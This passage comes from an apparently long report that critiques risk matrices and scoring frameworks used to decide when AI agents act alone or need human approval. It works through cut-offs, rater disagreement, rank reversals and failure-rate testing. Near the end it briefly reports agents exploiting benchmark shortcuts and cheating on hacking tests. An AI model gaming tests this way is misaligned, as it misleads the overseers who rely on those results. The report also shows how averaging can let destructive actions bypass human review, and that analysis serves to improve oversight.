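A boundary has its worst effect when no level lies between the extremes. Cox's betweenness condition requires that a small change never move a risk straight from the lowest level to the highest. The example grid meets this condition because the audit tier always lies between acting alone and asking for approval. Microsoft's sample script for coding agents has no middle outcome, so one borderline label decides which extreme applies.

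### Where the cut-offs come from

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel looked for the reasoning behind the bands in published risk matrices. According to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, they searched a database of petroleum-engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped the 120 from before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended a matrix as good practice and showed one in use, and removed papers that repeated the same example, which left 30.

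Thomas and colleagues concluded that there is no scientific method for choosing the bands. Many practitioners use whatever ranges are in their company's best-practice documents. To see how much the choice matters, they used one multiplier to set the width of all the middle bands and then varied it. The order of the risks depended on the multiplier in every case except one, where they varied the consequence bands and higher scores meant worse consequences. A small change in the bands could cause a large change in priorities.

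The same thing happens in the example grid. The table below keeps the three actions, the loss bands and the rule for turning scores into tiers, and changes only the likelihood cut-offs, which are still a factor of ten apart in each row.

| Likelihood cut-offs | Supplier payment | Contract renewal | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% (original) | 12, approval | 12, approval | 10, audit |
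| 0.05%, 0.5%, 5%, 50% | 9, audit | 12, approval | 5, alone |
| 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% | 15, approval | 15, approval | 15, approval |

The same migration can fall into any of the three tiers. The agent would destroy $5 million of records just as often in the second row, where nobody checks its work, as in the third, where a human must approve it. The common advice to space bands by factors of ten doesn't cover where the bands should start.

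The direction of the numbering can also change how risks rank. Of the 30 papers, five gave lower numbers to worse risks and 25 gave them higher numbers. In the example grid, where higher numbers are worse, the payment scores 4 × 3 = 12 and ranks ahead of the migration, which scores 2 × 5 = 10. If the designer reverses the numbering so that 1 is the worst band, the payment scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the migration scores 4 × 1 = 4, so the migration ranks first. Both numberings contain the same information, and the only reason to choose one over the other is habit.

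The cut-offs in the grids for AI agents have no firmer basis. Satta Chiris and Mishra present AURA's cut-offs of 30 and 60 as a sample that users can change, and don't derive them from losses, failure rates or the cost of a reviewer's time. In one place they say the system sends an action to a human at 60, but in another they say it blocks the action.

AURA's website sign-up example scores 58, two points below a cut-off. The system rates the action on five dimensions, and if all five had equal weight, a rating 0.1 higher on any one of them would bring the score to 60. AURA can call in a human when it is uncertain, for example when its memory holds few similar actions or when ratings in different contexts conflict, but closeness to a cut-off is not one of the listed triggers.

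Narayanan and Nagaraj's cut-offs of 28.5 and 15.2 are exactly 75% and 40% of the maximum score. The decimals make them look more precise, but round fractions of a scale don't show at what point a bank would want more testing. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of how well embodied agents such as robots reason about safety, divides severity scores from 1 to 10 into four levels with lines at 4, 7 and 8.5. The two upper levels are half as wide as the two lower ones. This might be sensible if severe hazards deserve finer distinctions, but equal widths would put some hazards in a different level.

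### How people choose a band

Even with well-chosen cut-offs, someone has to decide which band an action belongs in. Many scales describe their bands in words such as "unlikely" or "remote", which people understand differently.

The best evidence comes from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives each of its probability terms a numerical meaning, so that "very likely" means a probability of more than 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put a number on each term. Their numbers differed significantly from the official ones, even when they had the IPCC's guidelines in front of them. According to Budescu (2016), readers took the terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

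People interpret words like "unlikely" differently, which can make a risk on a matrix seem lower or higher than it is. An assessor who thinks "unlikely" means about 30% will want a stronger word for a 5% risk, and may put it in a lower band than the designer intended. A manager who reads "unlikely" in the finished table may think the risk is 30% and worry too much.

Printing the numbers beside the words helps. Budescu describes an experiment in which one group saw IPCC sentences with a separate translation table, while another always saw the word and its range together, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group interpreted the terms more closely to their official meanings and distinguished better between them. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) tested different formats on 924 people, using the numerical guidelines of the US intelligence agencies, and reports that a separate guideline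 is less reliable because readers often ignore it. Jensen and Hansen instead had people mark where each word belonged on a scale, and used the answers to recommend sets of names for the rows and columns of a matrix.

The example grid avoids this difficulty because its bands are numbers, but many scales for agents do not avoid it. An assessor using the *LM Agents* scale has to decide whether a bad outcome was "possible" or "likely". A mild outcome scores 2 if it was "possible" and 1 if it was "likely".

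People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel list this tendency, called centring bias, among the known flaws of risk matrices. Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *The Failure of Risk Management*, found that 75% of answers on five-point scales are 3s or 4s, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*.

In the example grid, if raters chose 3 or 4 three-quarters of the time on each axis, independently, 56% of actions would fall in four cells, with scores of 9, 12, 12 and 16. None of those cells lets the agent act alone. A score of 9 means an audit afterwards and the other scores mean approval first, so one point on either axis would often decide whether a human had to approve the action. Low-risk actions that raters had raised to a 3 would also fill the approvers' queue.

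A cluster of ratings in the middle doesn't prove bias, though. Companies may mostly rate moderate risks, because they skip trivial ones and have usually dealt with the extreme ones already. Ratings also don't always gather in the middle. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people and a language model rated the quality of AI counselling, and between 79% and 82% of each rater's scores were 4s and 5s. To find out whether a cluster comes from the raters or the risks, a company would need to compare the ratings with what later went wrong.

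Raters can disagree even when they have the same facts. Cox argues that nobody can rate severity objectively when the consequence is uncertain. Suppose that nine out of ten bad contract renewals cost $500 and the tenth costs $50,000. One assessor rates the typical loss (band 2), another rates the average loss of $5,450 (band 3), and a third rates the worst case (band 4). With the likelihood in band 4, the scores are 8, 12 and 16. Under the first score, the agent can renew contracts with an audit afterwards, while the other two require approval. All three assessors have followed the instructions, because the grid defines severity only as "loss if it fails".

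### Whether raters agree about an agent's actions

A company could test this cheaply by giving several employees the same list of agent actions, having each fill in the grid separately, and counting how often they arrive at the same tier. No one seems to have run such a test on any of the published grids that set an agent's autonomy. Related experiments have had mixed results.

The most relevant study, *AURA-Eval* (2026), measures whether a language model gives the same verdict each time it judges whether agents notice risks and act safely. It is separate from Satta Chiris and Mishra's similarly named framework. Three models each judged 243 samples three times, with the randomness setting at its lowest. Depending on the model and the question, they gave the same verdict all three times for 86.6% to 98.8% of the samples. That is fairly consistent, but in the worst case about one sample in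 seven got different verdicts from the same model on the same evidence. If a company used such a model to decide which actions need approval, the decision for some actions could depend on when it ran the check.

Different models can also rate severity consistently. For *CAPSafe*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 separately rated the severity of a list of hazards, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. People compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels and agreed with the models' order on 28 of them (93.3%). A third model, GPT-5.2, judged all such pairs and agreed on 84%.

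These numbers measure agreement on order, but a tier depends on the level of the rating. Two raters can agree perfectly on which hazards are worse while one rates everything two points lower, so a fixed cut-off can put the same hazard in different tiers. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) had 50 cybersecurity professionals and five language models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate the same security scenarios from 0 to 10. The models consistently gave lower ratings than the professionals. This doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because the comparison was with the experts' opinions and not with actual breaches. But under a fixed cut-off like AURA's, a model that rates risks lower than a human does will let more actions through.

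People sometimes disagree with each other too. The two human raters in *PsychAgent* gave exactly the same score 74% of the time, even though most of their scores were 4s and 5s. They were rating counselling, not risk, so the figure is only a rough guide. If two people agreed that often on each axis of a risk matrix, and their disagreements on the two axes were independent, they would choose the same cell about 55% of the time. They would agree on the tier more often, because neighbouring cells are often in the same tier.

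*Read and Ignore* (2026) examines a case closer to agents at work. Practitioners and a language model rated 289 runs of self-directed agents in public-service scenarios, with two people rating 59 of the runs. The raters recorded which of five types of risk applied to a run, but not how serious the risk was. In 91% to 99% of runs, depending on the kind of run, the model and the humans agreed on whether AI misalignment was involved. Such percentages can be misleadingly high when a label rarely applies, because two raters who never tick it will nearly always agree. The study therefore also uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For a field called "work roles", the kappa between the model and the humans rose from 0.50 to 0.63 after a revision and a second round of rating. This suggests that some disagreement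 comes from unclear instructions, which a company can fix.

AURA would also make ratings more consistent by storing them. When an agent proposes an action identical to an earlier one, the system reuses the old score, so an error in the first rating carries over to every repeat. If the model happens to give an action 29 the first time, when it would usually give it 33, the system will approve that action automatically until someone finds the stored score and corrects it.

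## Combining two ratings into one: scores that reverse the true order

The example grid multiplies the two band numbers, so the supplier payment, with an expected loss of $40, scores higher than the database migration, with an expected loss of $1,000. This is a rank reversal, in which the smaller risk gets the higher score.

The contract renewal has an expected loss of $810 and also scores 12, so it ranks above the migration as well. Of the three pairs of actions, the grid puts two in the wrong order and ties the third. Ranking the actions at random would put half the pairs in the right order on average.

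### Why ranks don't multiply

Band numbers give only an order, so a designer could number the five loss bands 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 instead of 1 to 5 without changing the bands. But this would change the scores calculated from them.

| Numbers on the loss bands | Supplier payment | Database migration | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Payment |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 6 = 12 | Tie |
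| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 7 = 14 | Migration |

The actions are the same in all three rows, so the order of the scores comes from the choice of labels. Krisper observes that few people would multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact", but that the multiplication seems plausible once the words are replaced with 3 and 2. He then asks what the resulting 6 means.

Averaging the two ratings also gives results that depend on the numbers assigned to the bands. The payment and the migration both average 3.5 with the usual numbers, but if the top band is numbered 7 instead of 5, the migration averages 4.5. Adding ranks is easier to defend when neighbouring bands are a constant factor apart, though that defence depends on the widths of the bands.

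Multiplication also gives middling ratings a higher score than lopsided ones with the same sum. Ratings of 3 and 4 score 12, but ratings of 2 and 5 score only 10. A rare but very severe failure has lopsided ratings, so multiplication tends to rank it below a moderate failure that happens moderately often.

The same problem arises in failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a process could fail and rate each one on severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies the method to checks on individual patients' radiotherapy, acknowledges that the multiplication lacks formal validity, as do statements such as "twice the risk" and averages over several raters. It also warns that many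 combinations give the same number. If all three scales run from 1 to 10, for example, 24 combinations give 60. One has the highest severity and the lowest occurrence (10 × 1 × 6), and another has the reverse (1 × 10 × 6).

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority still scores safety risks with the same 25 products as the example grid, according to its *General aviation policy framework appendix B*. A "likely" risk of medium impact scores 12, and an "unlikely" one of very high impact scores 10.

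Weights don't solve the problem. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) examines a US Army matrix that gives consequence a weight of 0.6 and likelihood a weight of 0.4, and finds no reason given for the numbering or the weights. Wall writes the formula as a product of the two weighted ranks, which makes every score 0.24 times the unweighted one and leaves the order unchanged. But the scores printed in the matrix are weighted sums. An "almost certain" and "catastrophic" event, for instance, gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. Weights can change the order of sums. An "almost certain" but "negligible" event ties with an "unlikely" and "serious" one at 2.6, while with equal weights the negligible event would rank higher.

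Wall thinks risk matrices have a more basic flaw, because risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, and a two-axis table leaves this out. In his example, a model simulates the cost of earthquake damage over 20 years. The same simulated costs are a significant risk for a manager who regards a cost of 20 as neutral, but an insignificant one for a manager whose neutral point is above about 27.8. Expected loss leaves out this preference too, but a manager can adjust it for the firm's aversion to large losses, whereas a product of ranks already contains a trade-off between likelihood and severity that nobody chose.

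### Cox's three conditions

A matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order even if nobody multiplies the ratings. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an older edition of the US military standard, 882C, which assigns a risk level to each cell. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. A one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak is a Medium risk, while a ten-pound spill is marginal or critical, so the second is High. But the first leak loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

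Cox therefore asked what rules a matrix would have to follow to avoid the worst reversals. Eight to Late goes through his argument, which makes two assumptions. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with evenly spaced bands, and risk is likelihood multiplied by severity. Cox sets three conditions:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. Yellow cells may overlap with both.
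- **Betweenness.** This is the condition, already met, that a risk can't jump straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks get the same colour, at least at the extremes. A cell is green if its risks are as small as those in other green cells and never as large as those in a red cell. The rule for red is the mirror image. A cell can be yellow only if it overlaps with both or lies between them.

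Cox limits the third condition to the extremes because a full version is impossible. On a chart with severity along the bottom and likelihood up the side, points with equal risk form a curve that slopes downwards. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so the curve must cut through cells.

With three bands on each axis, divided at 1/3 and 2/3, the argument goes like this:

1. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose the bottom right cell is green and the cell above it is red. A risk with likelihood 0.32 and severity 0.98 lies in the green cell and equals 0.31. A risk with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.68 lies in the red cell and equals 0.24. This breaks weak consistency, and one can find such a pair at any edge between red and green. A matrix with red and green cells therefore needs a third colour.
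2. No cell in the bottom row or left column can be red. All of these cells include risks close to 0, while the green cell in the bottom left corner includes risks of up to 0.11.
3. All cells in the bottom row and left column must be green. They contain risks as small as those in the corner cell, and betweenness rules out making them yellow. The full proof of this step is longer, and Eight to Late gives only an outline.
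4. No cell in the second row from the bottom or the second column from the left can be red, because each of them shares an edge with a green cell.

These rules leave a designer almost no freedom. No 2×2 matrix can meet them. With three colours, the rules permit only one colouring for a 3×3 matrix, one for a 4×4 and two for a 5×5.

| Matrix | Green | Red | Yellow | Permitted colourings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
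| 3×3 | Left column and bottom row (5 cells) | Top right cell | 3 cells | 1 |
| 4×4 | Left column and bottom row (7 cells) | Four cells in the top right corner | 5 cells | 1 |
| 5×5 | Left column and bottom row (9 cells), with or without the next cell up the diagonal | The top right block of nine, without its lower left cell (8 cells) | 7 or 8 cells | 2 |

Because the bottom row is green, even the worst outcome counts as a low risk if its likelihood is in the lowest band, which is a poor way to rate catastrophes.

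Few published matrices follow the rules. According to JPT's summary of a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, most of the oil-industry papers they examined had matrices with inconsistent colours, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

### Evenly spaced bands

The example grid's three tiers exactly match one of the two 5×5 patterns the rules permit, but the grid still ranks the payment above the migration.

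The reversal arises partly because the migration is in the audit tier, which corresponds to yellow, and the colours guarantee nothing about yellow cells. The uneven bands make the reversal much larger. If the bands were evenly spaced, the migration's cell would cover risks from 0.16 to 0.40 and the payment's cell would cover risks from 0.24 to 0.48, so the migration could be at most 1.7 times as risky as the payment. In the example grid, the migration's expected loss is 25 times the payment's.

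The difference arises because the example grid's bands are a factor of ten apart. With that spacing, even the guarantee about green and red fails. An action with a 0.009% chance of losing $5 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the agent acts alone, although the expected loss is $450. An action with a 0.11% chance of losing $11,000 scores 3 × 4 = 12 and needs approval, although the expected loss is about $12.

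Evenly spaced bands are a poor choice for agents, because nearly every failure rate a company would tolerate falls in the lowest band. But if a designer copies Cox's colour pattern onto bands that suit agents, the pattern's guarantee no longer holds.

Some practitioners think Cox's argument doesn't apply to the way they use matrices. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman objects that probability and impact are both distributions, so one can't simply multiply them. He describes a crewed spaceflight programme where engineers define each of the five levels in specific technical terms for each class of risk, such as propulsion, and a risk board places each risk using those definitions. The blog's author agrees that distributions are better when a project can justify the effort. But he replies that Cox's conditions apply when people define risk by a formula such as probability times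 impact, which they often do because the true distributions are hard to find. Cox's conditions therefore apply to the agent grids that multiply their ratings. Microsoft's table of software changes has no formula and is closer to Alleman's practice.

### When the rare failures are the costly ones

Cox warns that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood falls as severity rises, and gives a 2×2 matrix as an example. A risk is rated high if frequency and severity are both high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose the line between low and high is at 0.5 on each axis, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.75.

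| Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Risk (severity × frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

The product is largest when the two numbers are about equal, and on this line those risks fall in the low cell. Risks near the ends of the line have one high rating, so they count as medium, but their products are small. Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one. A manager who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would be wrong every time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

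The example is extreme, since real risks don't lie on a perfect line. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu looked for the effect in real data in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015). They expected the pattern to be common, because risk management has made the most serious hazards rarer.

They used estimates of how common twelve blood infections were in Canada between 1987 and 1996, mostly among blood donors. They rated the severity of each infection with criteria adapted from Britain's National Health Service, and gave each severity category ten times the value of the one below. HIV had the highest severity and a frequency of one in a million, while TT virus had the lowest severity and a frequency of three in ten. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the more severe of any two infections is always the rarer.

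The matrix did better than the theory suggested it might. It rated two infections medium and ten low, and both medium infections had larger calculated risks than all ten low ones. Of the 66 pairs of infections, the matrix ordered 20 correctly, tied 46 and reversed none. But tied infections could differ in calculated risk by a factor of 1,000, since risks in the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3.

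To produce a reversal, Vatanpour and colleagues had to generate four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus was rated low, with a risk of 3 according to the data and 10 according to the curve. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope for these data, and that people should keep using risk matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

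The test was also fairly lenient. The assessors chose the severity values themselves, using one round number for each category, so the matrix and the calculated risks it was checked against used the same severity ratings. Separate measurements of harm might have revealed reversals that this method couldn't. Blood services had already reduced the worst risks, so the high and very high categories were empty.

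A matrix that sets agent autonomy will often fail by giving unequal risks the same score. Whether it reverses the order of risks depends on which risks a company has. The example grid works badly for the payment, the renewal and the migration because the task with the largest potential loss is the least likely to fail.

### An average can hide the worst rating

AURA, the scoring system by Satta Chiris and Mishra, combines its ratings with a weighted average. Suppose that it rates an action on ten dimensions with equal weights. The action permanently deletes records and so gets 1.0 for reversibility, the maximum. The other nine ratings are 0.1. The score is

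100 × (1.0 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 19

which is well below the sample threshold of 30, so the system approves the deletion automatically. More bad ratings change the result only slowly.

| Dimensions rated 1.0 | Dimensions rated 0.1 | Score | Response under the sample thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 | Approves automatically |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | Approves automatically |
| 3 | 7 | 37 | Applies a safeguard |
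| 5 | 5 | 55 | Applies a safeguard |
| 6 | 4 | 64 | Sends to a human |

An action can have the worst possible rating on five of the ten dimensions without reaching a human through its score.

The score also depends on the number of dimensions, and a language model can add dimensions while the system runs. One rating of 1.0 with the rest at 0.1 gives a score of 28 with five dimensions and 14.5 with 20. Each low-rated dimension the model adds lowers the score of a dangerous action, although the action hasn't changed.

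For such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra include a review of outliers, which depends on the variance of the ratings. An organisation can also use high variance as a reason to call in a human. Satta Chiris and Mishra also define a "concentration coefficient" on a scale from 0 to 100. In the deletion example, the variance is 0.073 and the coefficient would be 54.

This reply is sensible but has two problems. First, it doesn't specify how high the variance must be to trigger a review. In the sign-up example, the variance is 0.07, almost the same as for the deletion, and the score of 58 determines the response. Second, the variance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With one rating of 1.0 and the rest at 0.1, it is 0.13 for five dimensions and 0.038 for 20. A fixed variance limit would therefore stop working when there are many dimensions, which is when the average most hides a single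 high rating.

AURA also lets an organisation write its own rules, which would work better. One example escalates an action if its legal risk is medium or its overall risk is high. A similar rule that sent every action with a reversibility rating above 0.8 to a human would catch the deletion however many dimensions there were. But the default thresholds don't include that rule, so the organisation has to write it.

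### The highest rating decides

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* sets the tier of any agent short of full autonomy to its highest score, and the average score never affects the tier. The framework's rationale is that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one.

Taking the highest score is also valid for ranks, because it uses only their order. Renumbering the levels from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 7 would leave every agent in the same tier. But the method requires a 3 on one dimension to be about as serious as a 3 on another. This isn't obvious in the framework's rubric, which gives a 3 to both long-term memory (for persistence) and irreversible actions (for reversibility).

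The price of the rule is that many agents reach the top tier. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, the share of agents with at least one 3 would be

1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

Real scores aren't independent. Of the 84 scores for the framework's seven typical agents, 11 (13%) are 3s. Independent scores at that rate would put 81% of agents in the top tier, but only four of the seven (57%) are there, because the self-directed agent and the physical agent have four 3s each. The share of a company's agents in the top tier is therefore probably lower than the simple formula suggests, though still high.

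The same rule leaves the lowest tier almost empty. A separate table in the framework lists the lowest tier as the expected one for a tool that only suggests code to a programmer. But when the framework's designers score such a tool, it lands in the middle tier because it remembers the current session and can see confidential code.

The designers consider the objection that the rule is too restrictive, citing speech-recognition software in Britain's National Health Service that had high-risk features but greatly improved clinical efficiency. They answer that early warnings encourage developers to build safeguards, which helps innovation in the long run. That may be true, but if most agents are in the top tier, a company can no longer use the tier to decide which of them deserves the most attention.

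Taking the highest score can also rank risks in the wrong order. A chatbot that handles only public information but remembers its user's preferences from month to month gets a 3 for persistence, which puts it in the top tier even if it scores 1 on everything else. An agent that scores 2 on all twelve dimensions is in the middle tier, although it changes content in several internal systems, its errors can spread along a chain of tasks, and people can undo only some of its actions. With equal weights, AURA's average would rank the second agent as riskier. The two orders can't both be right, and neither method links its scores to money or injuries, so there is no way to tell from the scores which order is wrong.

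Chip maker NVIDIA uses both approaches to assess its own AI models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary assessment that rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three ratings. An agent that acts without user approval gets a 5, even if it only counts people entering a shop. A 5 requires approval by an independent committee and a detailed assessment, which multiplies ratings. Teams can lower the level by technically restricting what the model can be used for.

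### Longer formulas

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is rated from 1 to 4, and the other four ratings can each be 0.5, 1 or 2. Severity is the sum of duration and speed of onset, so the score doesn't include how much harm the hazard does. An agent that deletes one file would get the same severity as one that deletes every file if both deletions were permanent and instantaneous. A permanent harm that builds up gradually (2 + 0.5) also gets the same severity as a brief one that strikes at once (0.5 + 2). An agent that slowly corrupts a customer database would therefore get the same severity as one that takes a website down for a minute.

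The last bracket lowers the score of hazards that people can easily detect. Krisper objects to the same feature in failure mode and effects analysis, and asks whether a hazard is less severe just because we can detect it. Detection reduces harm if someone can act on it in time, as with a slow data leak, but it makes little difference to a wire transfer that nobody can recall.

Adding and multiplying these ratings also leaves large gaps between the possible scores. The highest score below 64 is 48. The template for the method gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which the formula can't produce, and then reduces it to 5 after three safeguards. Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact number provides little insight and that the relative level of risk across models and risk types is far more valuable. But that ranking can change when someone picks different numbers for the same labels.

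A score like 5 also needs a limit to compare it with. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, including NVIDIA's, against 65 weighted criteria. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the most risk the company will accept (its risk tolerance) in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

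Formulas with many factors can also count the same thing more than once. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) scores security weaknesses in the servers that connect AI agents to outside tools. It converts categories from public databases of software flaws into whole numbers and multiplies likelihood by impact. Likelihood is the product of three numbers: how likely attackers are to attempt the type of attack, how likely they are to exploit the weakness, and how many ways the weakness can get into the code. If low, medium and high become 1, 2 and 3, a weakness that is low on the first two but can get in by three routes has a likelihood of 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. One that is medium on the first, low on the second and can get in by one route has a likelihood of 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. But the assessors have already found the weakness in a server, so the number of ways it could have got there has little bearing on whether anyone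 will attack it.

A milder version of this question arises with the framework from Singapore's IMDA, which lists access to external systems as a factor in both likelihood and impact. IMDA gives no formula, but a company might well rate both and multiply the ratings. If connecting an agent to an outside service raised each rating from 3 to 4, the score would rise from 9 to 16, and under the example grid the action would move from an audit to approval. This isn't necessarily double counting, because access raises the two ratings for different reasons, and a failure that is ten times as likely and does ten times the damage has 100 times the expected loss.

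Listing access twice may even make the order more reliable. Actions that use external systems would tend to get high ratings on both axes, and other actions low ratings on both, so actions would tend to lie along the diagonal on which the scores rank them correctly. But the second axis would then add less information. Krisper points out that if two scales always showed the same value, one of them would be enough.

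## Rating how likely an agent is to fail

An engineer who rates the chance of a burst hydraulic line can look at how often similar lines have burst on similar trucks. A rating for an AI agent also needs a comparison group, but it is harder to say what belongs in it. If a company writes that its agent has a 2% chance of botching a supplier payment, it could mean 2% of the payments in a test last spring, 2% of all payments under the current model, or 2% of payments after a person has checked them. The example grid defines likelihood only as failure per action, and few companies could confirm that an agent belongs in its lowest band, under 0.01%.

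### How many clean runs a low rating takes

Suppose a company tests an agent n times and sees no failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to put a limit on p is to find the value at which a clean series would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

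p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but n clean runs can't show that it is.

The table applies the bound to the example grid's cut-offs, on the assumption that the company makes 200 supplier payments every working day and migrates one database a week.

| To show that the rate is below | Clean runs needed | Time at 200 a day | Time at one a week |
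|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Under a day | 7 months |
| 1% | 299 | 2 working days | 6 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 working days | 58 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 150 working days | 576 years |

The example put the migration in the band from 0.01% to 0.1% on the assumption that its failure rate was exactly 0.02%. A company that relied on its own record would need 58 years of migrations without a failure to justify that band. It could rehearse on copies of the database instead, but 3,000 rehearsals are a large project, and a copy may lack whatever causes failures in the live system.

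If one of n runs fails, the bound is about 4.7 ÷ n, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. If the people or programs that check the runs notice only half of the failures, the company needs twice as many clean runs to support the same claim.

Someone must also choose which failure rate to record when an agent passes every test. Suppose it passes all 165. The observed failure rate is 0%, which is band 1. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives 1 ÷ 167, or 0.6%, which is band 3. The upper bound is 1.8%, which is band 4. For an action that could lose more than $100,000, the same test results therefore score 5, 15 or 20. The agent acts alone if the score is 5 and waits for a human if it is 15 or 20.

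### The size of current agent tests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent issues refunds and changes bookings in simulated customer service. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. Each model attempted every remaining task five times.

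A model that never failed would have 825 clean runs on GAIA, which would put an upper bound of 0.36% on its failure rate. That bound is valid only if the five attempts at each task are independent. If a model always passes or always fails a given task, the four repeats add no information, and the bound rises to 1.8%. For τ-bench the two bounds are 2.3% and 10.9%. Even a perfect result on either test would therefore leave the agent in band 3 or above in the example grid. The flawed τ-bench tasks are a further obstacle, because a test can't establish a failure rate of 0.1% if more than 0.1% of its reference answers are wrong.

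None of the models was close to perfect consistency. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues took the share of the five runs that succeeded, p, and computed

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues scored each model's consistency on a task as 1 if all five runs succeeded or all five failed, 0.36 if one run differed from the other four, and 0.04 if the split was three to two. Averaged over the tasks, the scores were modest for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. For most of the models, the randomness setting was zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. An assessor who watches an agent complete a task once therefore learns rather little about whether it will complete the same task again.

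Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. However, the models handled tool timeouts and errors well, and recent ones broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, such as the rule to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. The most common violation for all of the models was a wrong charge or refund. That is a poor sign for an agent that pays suppliers, although serving simulated airline customers is a different job.

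Many models also did worse when a tester reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". If a company tests its agent with requests written by its own staff, the failure rate it measures may not hold for its customers' requests.

Where tests are scarce, a grid could use the agent's own confidence in each action, but only if that confidence helps tell risky actions from safe ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which actions are more likely to fail. Dayos already logs a confidence score for every ticket in its lowest tier. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matches their average success better than earlier models' did. Recent models' confidence also became better at separating successes from failures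 on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it seems if the agent can pass without doing the task as intended. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores and that evaluations seldom detect this. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability.

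For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, demonstrating that rate through flight alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Aviation regulators therefore depend heavily on analysis of the design, and they also require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Agents built on language models currently fail that requirement, so assessing them depends more on testing.

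### The same model at 0%, 0.06% and 29%

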